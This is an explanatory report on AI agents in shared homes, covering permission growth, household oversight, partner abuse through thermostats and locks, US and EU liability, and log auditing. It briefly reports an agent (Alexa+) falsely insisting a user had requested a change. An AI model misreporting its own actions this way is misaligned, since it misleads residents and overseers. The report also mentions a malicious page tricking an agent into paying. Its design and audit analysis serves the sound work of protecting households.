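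The third approach is to start with a narrow permission and **widen it as the agent builds up a good record**. This is how people come to trust a cleaner or a babysitter, and it means no one has to guess at the start how reliable the agent is. The weakness of this approach is that a record of approvals can be misleading. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

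Unnoticed mistakes also look like good conduct. Suppose an agent gets one action in 50 wrong and people notice one mistake in five. The chance that it completes 100 actions without anyone noticing a mistake is:

(1 − 0.02 × 0.2)^100 ≈ 67%

An agent that makes about two mistakes per hundred actions would appear to have a perfect record two times in three. The household would have to check a sample of the agent's actions against what happened at home before counting them in its favour.

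A good record also covers only the conditions in which the agent earned it. A winter of sensible heating decisions is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a heatwave, and no evidence of whether it should be able to buy groceries. The record also becomes weaker evidence when the company replaces the agent's language model.

For most homes, a narrow permission that a person can widen is the best of these choices, as long as the agent never widens it on its own. Yan proposes that software look for patterns in people's answers and suggest a specific rule for them to confirm. For example, after someone approves the same brand of coffee at $12 three times, the agent could ask whether to raise the limit for that item to $12. It should ask at a quiet moment, separately from any order, so that nobody agrees just to get the shopping delivered.

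## Who oversees the agent when several people share a home?

Requiring approval before an agent's permissions are widened protects only the people who are asked. In the house with the cold bedroom, the request would go to the account holder at work, and the night worker upstairs would not be told. Phone alerts and logs have the same problem, because by default they go to whoever set up the account.

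### Pilots and passengers

In many homes, one person chooses, installs and configures the devices. *We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) uses "pilot" for this person and "passengers" for the other household members, who don't add new functions.

Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner described a similar division in 2019 after studying 18 people in shared smart homes. According to *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022), they found that the technology reproduced existing household power relations, such as those between parents and children, and gave the person who led the installation more functions than anyone else. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026) cites their finding that other household members had trouble controlling the home when this person was away.

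Ordinary software design can create the imbalance without anyone intending it. A participant in *Control in Context* (2026) reported that they could add routines in the Tapo app that their wife couldn't change. Copeland's *Smart Home* explains that when one user of the company's Sensi thermostats turns on geofencing, which sets the temperature by phone location, the system ignores other people's phones until they opt in. If the night worker had never opted in, the software would have treated the home as empty when the account holder left.

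Finer controls may not help households much, because people may not use them. For *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) built an app that could restrict access to a device by person, role or location. People without access could ask for it, and the app sent notifications about changes to devices. Nineteen participants in seven Seattle-area households used the app for about a month.

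Most households tried the restrictions for a few days and then dropped them. Only three roommates kept restrictions on their bedroom lights, and none of them tried to operate another's light. Participants mostly said they trusted each other, and several valued being able to turn off a forgotten light from anywhere. One woman gave her husband the "child" role because he had once caused confusion by pairing the same devices several times.

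Zeng and Roesner deliberately studied cooperative households, which they recruited through advertisements aimed at people interested in smart homes. Their results show that trust can substitute for access controls, but provide little evidence about homes where people don't trust each other.

### What each person can see, change and refuse

A partner without administrator rights can feel that a room is cold and turn the thermostat's dial, but may be unable to see or change the rule that set the temperature. Men often hold those rights. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), He, Lei and colleagues interviewed 18 domestic workers in Britain about their employers' homes and their own. One said that only her father could manage, delete or share the family's camera recordings, because he "sees himself as the head of the family". Others in such a home have to persuade him if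 they want to refuse.

**Children** usually have even less control, although *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of Taiwanese families, cites evidence that children can influence a household's energy use when they have real responsibility and access. They can often get around restrictions by using voice commands. In one of Zeng and Roesner's households, a boy too young for a phone operated devices through an Amazon Echo, which did not enforce the app's access rules.

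The mother-in-law in the same household also relied on the Echo because nobody had set up the app for her, so she could give commands but received no notifications. Relatives who live alone may have a device that someone else configured. One of He and colleagues' participants put a camera in a parent's home for caregiving and kept it away from private areas. It normally stays on standby and activates when it detects people. The participant chose these limits, and the interview doesn't show whether the parent could have refused the camera.

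Tenants may not know about monitoring they might want to refuse. Zeng and Roesner cite earlier interviews in which residents did not know that cameras automatically notified their landlord.

Guests can often give spoken commands, but they may leave a record they can't see. If a smart speaker doesn't recognise a voice, Google may store that person's requests in the owner's account, where the owner can read and delete them. Google asks owners to explain this to guests, so a guest's chance to object depends on the owner.

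Domestic workers have the most to lose by objecting. Several of He and colleagues' participants felt unable to refuse jobs with intrusive monitoring because they feared losing their income, their visa or future placements. One found a previous worker's name still stored in an employer's smart speaker and wondered what it would keep about her. 9to5Google's *Latest Google Home update speeds up Gemini* reports that a household can now ask a speaker "when did the nanny come home". The nanny may see the speaker without knowing it can answer this question. The household can also save the nanny's name to help the assistant search the camera history, as Android Authority's *Google Home is getting faster, better with context* (2026) confirms.

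### Abuse through thermostats, locks and cameras

The New York Times brought this problem to wide attention in 2018, when Bowles's *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* described a woman whose air conditioner switched off without her touching it and another whose front-door code changed every day. The newspaper conducted more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders, according to the Benton Institute's *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*. Devices often stayed in the home after a partner had left, and the partner kept using them to intimidate the person who remained. The US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) now warns that people can misuse home automation to monitor, harass and isolate survivors.

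Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It’s the Equivalent of Feeling Like You’re in Jail*, collected 39 cases of abuse through connected devices, including car trackers and home equipment. They interviewed three victims and 17 people who support victims. In seven interviews, people described harassment through the home itself. In one case, an abuser kept a woman awake by flickering the lights and raised her energy bill by changing the temperature. Another abuser changed the code on a shared lock and shut his partner out.

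Victims also had trouble taking back control. One tried to separate a video doorbell from an estranged partner's account, but Amazon said this required the partner's password. About half of those interviewed said an abuser might notice any change to a device, and some victims left the devices alone to avoid retaliation. Privacy International's *Internet of Things provides new vector for domestic abuse* likewise warns that uninstalling devices can lead to violence.

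These sources describe what happens but not how often. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control*, published by Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, cites a survey of more than 4,500 adults. In that survey, 51% had experienced some form of abuse through technology, and 37% of that group, or about 19% of all respondents, said it occurred in a relationship with a current or former partner. These figures cover all kinds of technology, so they don't show how common abuse through thermostats or locks is.

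### Blaming the agent

An advocate told Stephenson and colleagues about a woman whose partner was harassing her through a thermostat. She had no proof that he was responsible, but the advocate asked, "who else has that control?" In a home with an agent, the partner could blame the agent. Zeng and Roesner note that abusers have already passed off their remote control of devices as automatic behaviour.

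Real mistakes make the excuse more believable. Suppose an agent makes four unwanted temperature changes a month and a partner secretly makes two. If the changes look alike at the thermostat, the chance that the partner caused any one of them is:

2 / (2 + 4) ≈ 33%

Even if the victim suspects the right person, the partner can truthfully point to the agent's four mistakes.

With a language-model agent, the partner wouldn't need to send a command each time. He could tell it once to keep the heating low on weekdays "to save money", knowing who is home then. The agent would choose each later change itself, so a log entry reading "started by: agent" would be accurate but would hide his role. The entry should also identify the standing instruction and who gave it.

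The victim can't rely on the agent's explanation either. The agent might insist, as Alexa+ did about the light, that she had asked for the change herself. If her partner already says she is imagining things, that answer would seem to support the claim.

Removing the partner's account may not end the problem. BCSTH, a Canadian association of shelters, warns that routines can keep running even when no one has remote access. When a household removes someone's account, the software should list the rules and instructions that person created and suspend them until a remaining resident approves them.

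### Records that help both sides

Stephenson and colleagues recommend logs that record who took each action and that nobody can delete. Such logs could have given proof to a victim with a Ring doorbell. At the time of their paper, the doorbell recorded that somebody had watched the live camera but not who, and any user of the camera could delete the entry.

The same log can show an abuser when a partner comes and goes. In five of the 20 interviews, people described abusers who tracked a partner's movements through alarms, garage doors, lights and similar devices. Zeng and Roesner's participants reported no loss of privacy from notifications about each other's activity, but they already trusted the people who would see them. Keeping a detailed log is a seemingly neutral design decision, and *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (Slupska and Tanczer, 2021), which analysed a smart lock,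 found that such decisions can make controlling behaviour easier.

Several designs try to protect the person in the room without helping someone watching from elsewhere:

| Design | Main benefit | What a controlling person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in the room | Reaches people without an account | Give a false instruction that produces an innocent-looking notice |
| Physical control that always works | Needs no account, phone or permission | Reverse the change remotely, unless the software prevents it |
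| Separate accounts with graded rights | Shows who did what | Become the only administrator |
| Limits on remote history | Hides people's movements | Read the history at home, if they live there |
| Control based on residence | Removes former partners' access | Keep control while living there |

For heating, the physical control helps the most, provided that its setting lasts. If somebody turns the dial up, the software could block remote commands, automated rules and the agent from turning the heat down for four hours. Zeng and Roesner go further and suggest letting anyone near a device use its basic functions, as with a light switch. This would suit lamps and thermostats, but the lock on an outside door still has to keep strangers out. Anyone inside should be able to open it by hand.

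Stephenson and colleagues propose basing control on residence. Anyone living in a home could control the devices that affect it and would lose that control on moving out, with exceptions for children and guests. Somebody would still have to decide who lives there, and the device's owner might object.

Limiting what people can see of the history remotely has drawbacks. If an account holder who is away can see that the heating went down but not when people came and went, an honest household loses a little convenience, but a victim may need those times as evidence. One compromise is to keep the full record and show it only to people at home. That would stop a former partner from following somebody's movements, though not a current partner who lives there.

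A resident should also be able to turn off an alarm system's notifications without triggering another alert. One victim turned them off before leaving home so that her partner would be slower to notice she had gone. Allowing this would make the alarm less useful against a burglar who knew the code, but sending the alert could endanger someone trying to escape.

### Google Home's roles

Google made its current system of roles widely available in July 2025, according to CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* (2025). An Admin has full control and decides whether each Member gets two further permissions, Activity and Settings:

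| | See device history | Edit automations | Remove people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admin | Yes | Yes | Yes, including other Admins |
| Member | With Activity access | With Settings access | No |
| Child under 13 | Off by default | Off by default | No |
| Guest without an account | No | No | No |

Children can still do useful things, and Google's examples are turning lights on and off, controlling music and unlocking the door after school. A guest can ask a speaker to turn on Guest Mode, which keeps their requests out of the owner's account, but anybody else in the room can turn it off.

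These roles keep a babysitter from having too much power, but they treat one adult limiting another the same as a parent limiting a child. A partner with neither permission can't look up which automation lowers the heat or change it. If both partners are Admins, they have equal rights, but either can remove the other. Google notifies the person removed only after they have lost access.

Activity access also covers too much. Someone who wants to know why the bedroom got cold must also be given the camera, lock and presence history. Google can keep most of this history for up to 60 days and thermostat history for up to two years. A separate permission to see only the actions that affect one's own room would be safer.

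When a couple separates, the person who set up a thermostat, lock or camera may leave the home in the app, and the others then lose access to that device. The couple may not have thought about whose account they were using when they installed it.

### Two residents, two temperatures

Roommates already argue about who controls the thermostat. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) mentions roommates who control the temperature through an app that others in the home don't use. Suppose Ana, the account holder, shares a thermostat with her housemate Ben. Ana wants 19°C in the evening, Ben wants 23°C, and each tells the agent to follow their preference.

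The agent could try to minimise their combined discomfort. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an agent's task in this general form, with a weight for each person and fixed rules that it must not break. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance from the preferred temperature, the best setting is a weighted average:

T = (19 × Ana's weight + 23 × Ben's weight) / (sum of the weights)

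Equal weights give 21°C. If Ana's weight is three times Ben's because she owns the account, the result is 20°C. Ana and Ben disagree about which weights are fair, and they can't use the formula to decide that.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If Ben wants 23°C but asks for 27°C, averaging his request with Ana's 19°C gives him the 23°C he wants. Ana can respond by asking for 15°C, and soon neither request reflects what they actually want.

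A default that Ana and Ben have both accepted works better. *MAP* (2025) describes a language-model system for groups of users, and in one of its scenarios roommates have agreed on a normal setting of 70°F (about 21°C). The agent could take the middle value of Ana's request, Ben's request and that default. Neither can gain by exaggerating. If Ana asks for 19°C and Ben for 23°C, the middle value is 21°C, and it stays there if Ben asks for 27°C instead. If they want 22°C and 24°C on a cold night, it rises to 22°C.

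Ordinary software should do this calculation, because language models are less reliable when people disagree. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in simulated workplaces. When users' instructions conflicted, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in carrying out the right ones fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. Keeping users' information separate was also hard. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round of requests to 91.1% in the tenth. These figures don't transfer directly to homes, where no chief executive outranks everyone else. Yang and colleagues say authority should come from an explicit policy that users can contest, based on things like ownership, delegation and consent.

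The agent would also have to know who is speaking. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a benchmark for home agents, provides tools that compare voices and faces with samples the household has stored. Ben might reasonably refuse to give the agent a picture of his face just to ask for a warmer room, since he doesn't need to identify himself to turn a dial.

An agent can therefore justifiably keep to the default, show its reason on the thermostat and leave a manual change alone for a fixed time. If Ana and Ben keep turning the dial back and forth, it should stay out of the argument. If either of them asks it to change the temperature without the other knowing, it should refuse, and it shouldn't side with Ana just because she has the account.

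Ben may also have agreed to 21°C because he is afraid of Ana, and the agent can't detect this from the temperature setting. The home should therefore have a working dial and a safe minimum temperature whatever they have agreed, and Ana should not be able to switch off either one from her phone.

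## Who is legally responsible for what the agent does?

Nobody can sue a home agent, because software is not a legal person and has no money. When an agent causes a loss, the household bears the loss unless it can recover the money from a shop, a bank, an insurer or a manufacturer.

In three invented cases, an agent buys a coffee machine when the account holder only asked for the price, lowers the heating until a pipe freezes, and unlocks a door shortly before a burglar tries it. The likely results are:

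| | United States | European Union | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted order | The account holder pays, unless the shop takes the machine back | The account holder can usually return it, and owes nothing if the seller broke the order-button rule | The permission, and what the shop displayed before the order |
| Frozen pipe | The household or its insurer pays, unless it proves a defect or negligence | The manufacturer pays if the product was defective | Temperature settings, sensor readings, a plumber's report |
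| Burglary | The household or its insurer pays, unless it proves a defect or negligence | The manufacturer pays for injuries and damage if the product was defective; stolen goods are uncertain | The lock's log, and who switched off any PIN |

### An unwanted order in the United States

An account holder can't escape a purchase made by an agent just by showing that nobody reviewed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law for electronic contracts, while New York has its own statute. Section 14 of Michigan's version, the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The section also covers contracts between a program and a person.

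Section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The buyer must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This fits a person who types 11 instead of 1 on a badly designed order page, but it fits the coffee machine case poorly because the buyer's own agent made the mistake, and most shops show a confirmation page, which the agent clicked through.

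The bank is unlikely to refund the money either. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, protects people against unauthorised transfers, which are those that somebody else starts without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device". The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, defines this as a card, code or other means of access to the account. The exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

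According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, a consumer who gives an agent their credentials is responsible even for payments beyond what they intended. Switching off the agent's permission in an app may therefore not be enough. The account holder should also tell the bank and keep proof of when they did.

When a thief steals the login, the federal statute, as published by govinfo, generally limits the consumer's loss to $50 if they report the theft promptly. The consumer's liability is less clear when a malicious web page tricks the agent into paying, because the consumer gave the agent access but never dealt with the thief.

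Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may "unwittingly" have to pay for agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also requires them to correct "incorrect" transfers. Goodwin considers disputes between users and banks largely settled and expects the main disputes to be between users and the companies that run the agents.

A different rule applies to credit cards. A payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But cardholders can dispute charges for goods they refused to accept or that weren't delivered as agreed, so they have a stronger case if they send a coffee machine straight back than if somebody has used it.

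The law is stricter with a company that runs both the shop and the purchasing system. The Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2014 over children's purchases inside apps. Parents had stored a card in their accounts, and for a time children could buy virtual goods without a password. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that Amazon had unfairly billed customers for charges they had not authorised. In 2017 both sides dropped their appeals, and more than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds.

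The judge did not treat a stored card and a tablet in a child's hands as consent to every later charge, although together they resemble a standing permission. A shop whose own agent buys things on weak evidence of consent could face a similar case. But only the FTC can sue under that statute, so a customer with an unwanted coffee machine would have to rely on state consumer law or the shop's returns policy.

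### The order button in Europe

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive also requires online sellers to show the main characteristics of the goods and the total price directly before the consumer orders. The order button must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear, and if it doesn't, the consumer isn't bound by the order.

German courts enforce this rule but also consider the circumstances. In 2023 the Amtsgericht München, a local court, ordered a travel company to repay a customer €2,692.30 because its order page broke the rule. In 2026 the OLG München, the city's higher regional court, ruled against a man who had bought a car using a button marked "Bestellen" ("order"), because he could easily see that he would have to pay.

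The closest case to a home agent concerns Amazon's Dash buttons, small wireless devices that each reordered one product when pressed. The consumer group Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Amazon. Associated Press' *Court orders Amazon to end Wi-Fi button purchases in Germany* (2019) reports that Amazon reserved the right to change the price, the delivery cost and even the brand. Customers therefore couldn't know what they were agreeing to when they pressed the button.

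Amazon's other safeguards did not satisfy the courts. According to Stadler and Königseder's *Amazon Dash Button*, the first court held that information given at set-up has no effect on later orders and that a notification after the order comes too late. Customers could cancel free of charge within 15 minutes, but the higher court still upheld the ban in January 2019. Osborne Clarke's *German court upholds decision that the Amazon Dash button breaches consumer law* (2019) adds that the device lacked the required "pay now" label. Becker's *Verbot von Amazon Dash-Button* (2019) reports that the ruling was not yet final and that Amazon planned to seek permission for a further appeal.

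Many agents rely on these same safeguards: consent at set-up, a message afterwards and a short time to cancel. A seller whose own agent reorders detergent at that day's price looks even more exposed than Amazon was, since nobody presses anything. If the customer uses an independent agent, however, the seller can show that its page carried the right price and label. The customer would then have to argue that an agent's click doesn't count as their own acknowledgement, and a court might well disagree.

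The second protection is the right to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Since June 2026, sellers have had to offer an online function for withdrawing. The buyer can return the coffee machine, but food that spoils quickly is exempt, so a European whose agent bought eggs, as the journalist's did, would have to keep them.

### A frozen pipe in Europe

While a family is away for a week in January, their agent concludes that the house is empty and lowers the thermostat from 16°C to 5°C. The hall stays above freezing, but a pipe in an outside wall bursts, causing €14,000 of damage to the floors and ruining the €200 thermostat.

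The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It covers the damage to the floors but not the defective thermostat itself. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, the family would also have lost the first €500 of a claim for property damage.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text applied the new rules to products marketed after 9 December and the old rules to those marketed before 9 December, so neither covered products first sold on 9 December. The EU corrected this in May 2026.

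A thermostat bought in 2024 stays under the old liability rules even if it causes a pipe to burst in 2027, but an update could change that. According to the recitals in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product that an update substantially modifies counts as newly made available at the time of the update. The new rules may therefore apply if a company turns an old thermostat into a language-model agent in 2027, though no court has had the chance to decide this.

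The directive also needs national laws to put it into effect. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the German parliament passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had not yet sent a government bill to parliament by 4 December. A directive can't by itself create claims between private parties, so until Austria passes its law, a family there would have to rely on existing law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

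The family must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The court considers the product's foreseeable use, the products it connects to and any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A winter holiday is easy to foresee, so the family could argue that an agent that lowers the heating should allow for frost inside the walls as well as in the hall.

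Much of the proof sits on the manufacturer's computers. The directive deals with this in stages:

1. The family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the 5°C setting and a plumber's report.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.
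4. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the boiler had failed and the pipe would have frozen at any setting.

The court can order the manufacturer to disclose only evidence it still has. If the manufacturer deletes sensor readings after 30 days and the family comes home to a flood in week two, they should ask for the records at once.

The manufacturer can't avoid liability by blaming a later software update or a missing safety update if these were under its control, and it can't exclude liability in its terms of service. It may owe less if the family was also at fault, for example if the account holder ignored a frost warning. The directive doesn't apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a household that runs a volunteer's agent may have no software maker to claim against.

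A claimant has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. This helps when nobody notices the agent's action at first, but the right to claim generally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

### The same pipe in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and no federal statute matches the European presumptions. To prove a design defect in many states, the family would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the damage. A plausible alternative is an agent that keeps the heating higher when the forecast is below freezing. The family could also claim that the company was negligent.

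A physical thermostat is clearly a product, but American courts disagree about whether software is one, so a product liability claim over an agent that runs in the cloud is harder to win. Before trial, the family can demand the company's records, and a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence. But technical complexity alone doesn't shift the burden of proof to the company. Terms of service may also cap damages or require private arbitration, and an expert witness could cost more than a $14,000 claim is worth.

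In practice, the family would probably go to its insurer first. Standard American home policies cover damage from frozen pipes in an unoccupied house only if the owner took reasonable care to keep the heat on, or shut off the water and drained the pipes. A log showing that the family left the target at 16°C and the agent lowered it would help the family's claim, though the insurer might argue that relying on the agent was careless. If the insurer pays, it can pursue the manufacturer.

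From January 2026, California's AB 316 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The family must still prove the rest of its case.

### A burglary through an unlocked door

An agent misjudges a phone's location at two in the afternoon and unlocks the front door. A burglar walks in, takes a laptop and some jewellery, breaks a cabinet and injures a lodger.

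In the EU, the burglar's crime doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, because under the directive a third party's act makes no difference if the product was also defective. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, as a lock does if it unlocks when nobody is at the door. The lodger's injury and the cabinet are covered. The stolen laptop may not be, and courts will have to decide, because the directive lists "damage to, or destruction of, any property" and a stolen laptop is usually still intact.

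If the account holder had earlier switched off the PIN for unlocking, a court could reduce the account holder's compensation for that, but not the lodger's, because only the fault of the injured person, or of somebody they are responsible for, counts. This is one of the few rules that work better for the person without the account.

Responsibility is less clear if one company made the lock, another the agent and a third the platform that connects them. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. But a lock maker might argue that the household connected the agent without the company's involvement. Under the directive, a manufacturer is in control when it authorises or consents to a connection, so a lock maker that publishes an interface for outside agents would find this harder to argue.

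An American victim would have to prove a defect or negligence under state law. The manufacturer would probably blame the burglar, but a crime usually doesn't relieve a manufacturer of responsibility when the product exists to prevent that kind of crime.

Victims on both sides of the Atlantic must show that the agent unlocked the door and that the burglar came in through it. If the lock relocks after ten minutes, there is no broken frame or open door to find, so the lock's log may be the only evidence. An insurance claim can also depend on that log. German household policies typically cover burglary only if the thief broke in, climbed in or used a false key or similar means, so an insurer may refuse to pay if the thief simply turned the handle.

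### Getting the records

Victims can sometimes see the data without a lawsuit. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, entitles the user of a connected product to the readily available data it generates, free of charge. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also give users direct access where relevant and technically feasible. The Act also covers virtual assistants that interact with such products.

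The right to this data has two gaps that matter for home agents. First, it covers readings such as motion and temperature but generally not conclusions that a company derives from them with its own algorithms. The night worker in the cold-bedroom example could learn what the hall sensor recorded, but perhaps not how likely the software calculated it was that the house was empty. Second, the right belongs to people who own or rent the product or receive its service, so a partner or lodger may not qualify. A partner or lodger can still ask for their own personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), including conclusions about them.

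Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe security incident has occurred. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later, and they must also inform affected users. Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027. The Act places smart locks and home assistants in a category with stricter checks.

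If a hacker opened the door, the lock maker might therefore have to report it. A wrong guess about who is at home isn't a security incident, so a company wouldn't have to report it under this Act, even if such mistakes unlocked a thousand doors.

### Does the AI Act require human oversight?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can monitor, override and stop an AI system, but only if the system is high-risk, which most home agents are not. A household product is high-risk mainly if its AI is a safety component or is itself a regulated product, and product law also requires a third party to assess it.

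The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, gives a thermostat that learns household routines as an example of AI that is not a safety component, because its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. AI that controls combustion in a gas appliance may be a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. A footnote adds that smart door locks and some thermostats may also be safety components, depending on their design and on whether children or vulnerable people use them.

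The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition of a safety component still mentions danger to property, but this exception doesn't, so it is unclear whether the exception covers AI whose failure could burst a pipe.

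The same regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. Even then, the duty to design for oversight would fall on the company. A person who uses an agent privately at home has no duty under the Act to supervise it.

### Who should bear the risk?

The most common sort of loss is financial, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the new product liability directive covers harm to people and not lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by an AI agent. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by somebody's fault.

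In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk". Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act does little for households, because it doesn't compensate anybody and its oversight rules don't cover most of the AI systems they own.

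Consumer groups and industry had the same disagreement over the Dash button. Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Amazons Dash Button bricht Gesetze auf Knopfdruck* (2018) called the device a massive breach of the law because customers got too little information about the goods and their price. The trade association Bitkom, in *Neue digitale Geschäftsmodelle im Handel brauchen einen innovationsfreundlichen Rechtsrahmen* (2018), saw the ruling on the button as proof that the law was too inflexible for new digital business models.

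The case for making companies pay is that they can spread the cost across their customers and fix the cause. Suppose an agent causes one burst pipe a winter for every 20,000 homes, and each burst does €14,000 of damage. The company could cover every claim for 70 cents per home a winter, while an uninsured family would lose the full €14,000. The company can also see all the cases, and it has more reason to look for a pattern if it pays for each one.

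Companies can fairly argue that a household accepts some of the risk when it gives an agent broad powers to save money, and that a company liable for every loss will offer less automation or charge more for it. One way to divide liability is to hold companies responsible when an agent exceeds its permission and households responsible when it stays within it. That would be reasonable for somebody living alone, but in a shared home the lodger and the night worker would bear losses caused under a permission that somebody else gave.

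## How can an agent's behaviour in a home be audited?

Who should bear a loss, the company or the household, may depend on whether the agent stayed within its permission, so somebody has to be able to check. That check isn't enough, though, because the agent in the cold-bedroom example stayed within its permission and still left a resident cold.

### Who can see what

The project description for Northeastern University's *BehavIoT* calls connected devices closed systems that give consumers and investigators "little-to-no information" about whether a device is violating expectations. Four kinds of auditor could each see part of what happened:

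| Auditor | Can reach | Has trouble reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | The app's history, the rooms and the other people in the house | The software's calculations, other homes |
| Manufacturer | Commands, device states and software versions across its customers' homes | Who was really at home, other companies' devices |
| Independent laboratory | Devices it has bought, their network traffic and faults it creates on purpose | The company's servers, the habits of real families |
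| Regulator | Documents and records that the law lets it demand | Failures that nobody recorded or reported |

The manufacturer has by far the most data. If 10,000 homes each have a lock that opens four times a day, the manufacturer can collect data on 2,000 unlockings in 72 minutes, while one household would need more than a year. But the manufacturer's servers don't show whether anybody was at the door.

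An average over many homes can also hide frequent errors in one of them. Suppose one home in 1,000 has a phone that misreports its location, and 10% of that home's unlockings are wrong. If the locks in all the other homes work perfectly, the overall error rate is only 0.01%, but that family's door unlocks when it shouldn't about 12 times a month.

A resident has little data but can ask the person upstairs whether they were cold. A regulator may not know there is anything to ask about, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require companies to report an agent's wrong guesses about who is at home.

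### Sampling the log

The simplest method is to pick entries from the log at random and check whether each action was right. Suppose the agent gets a share p of its actions wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that n random actions contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An auditor who finds no errors in a sample of n actions can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, a sample of that size would be free of errors less than one time in 20.

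If an auditor checks 300 actions and finds no faults, the agent's fault rate is probably below 1%. An agent that acts 40 times a day produces 300 actions in about eight days, but one that unlocks a door four times a day takes 75 days. If the company updates the software in the meantime, the earlier unlockings are weak evidence about the new version, and the count should start again.

The calculation still works if the sample contains a mistake. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one mistake, or 1.6% for 300 actions, and to about 6.3/n with two, or 2.1%.

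A random sample of 300 actions with no errors puts the agent's overall error rate below 1%, but the rate for one kind of action could be higher. If unlocking the door accounts for four of the agent's 40 daily actions, the sample contains only about 30 unlockings. Thirty unlockings without an error only put the error rate for unlocking below 10%. An auditor should therefore check locks and purchases separately and leave random sampling for lamps and small temperature changes.

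Sampling works well for frequent mistakes that a reader can recognise from the log entry. Many mistakes, like the one in the cold bedroom, look correct in the log. If the auditor recognises only one error in five, finding no errors in 300 entries puts the true error rate below about 5%, not 1%. A sample also can't reveal actions missing from the log, and a sample from a week in July can't show how the agent handles frost.

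### Checking rules

A household or manufacturer can also write down conditions that must always hold, called invariants, such as "never unlock the door while everyone is away", and have software check every action in the log against them. This can find a single violation among a month's 1,200 actions. The software can also check each action before it happens and block any that would violate an invariant.

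A check of this kind can fail if the facts it uses are wrong. The rule "never set the heat below 18°C while somebody is home" would not have caught the cold bedroom, because the software had recorded the house as empty. An audit can also use what happened later. If a sensor detects movement indoors before any outside door has opened, somebody was at home all along. A rule that flags every "away" setting followed by such movement, or by somebody turning the dial, would have caught the mistake at noon.

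*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) tries to predict violations before they happen. In its example, a household agent puts water on to boil and leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. A rule forbids it to be away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. No violation occurs in the first nine minutes, but the danger is already growing.

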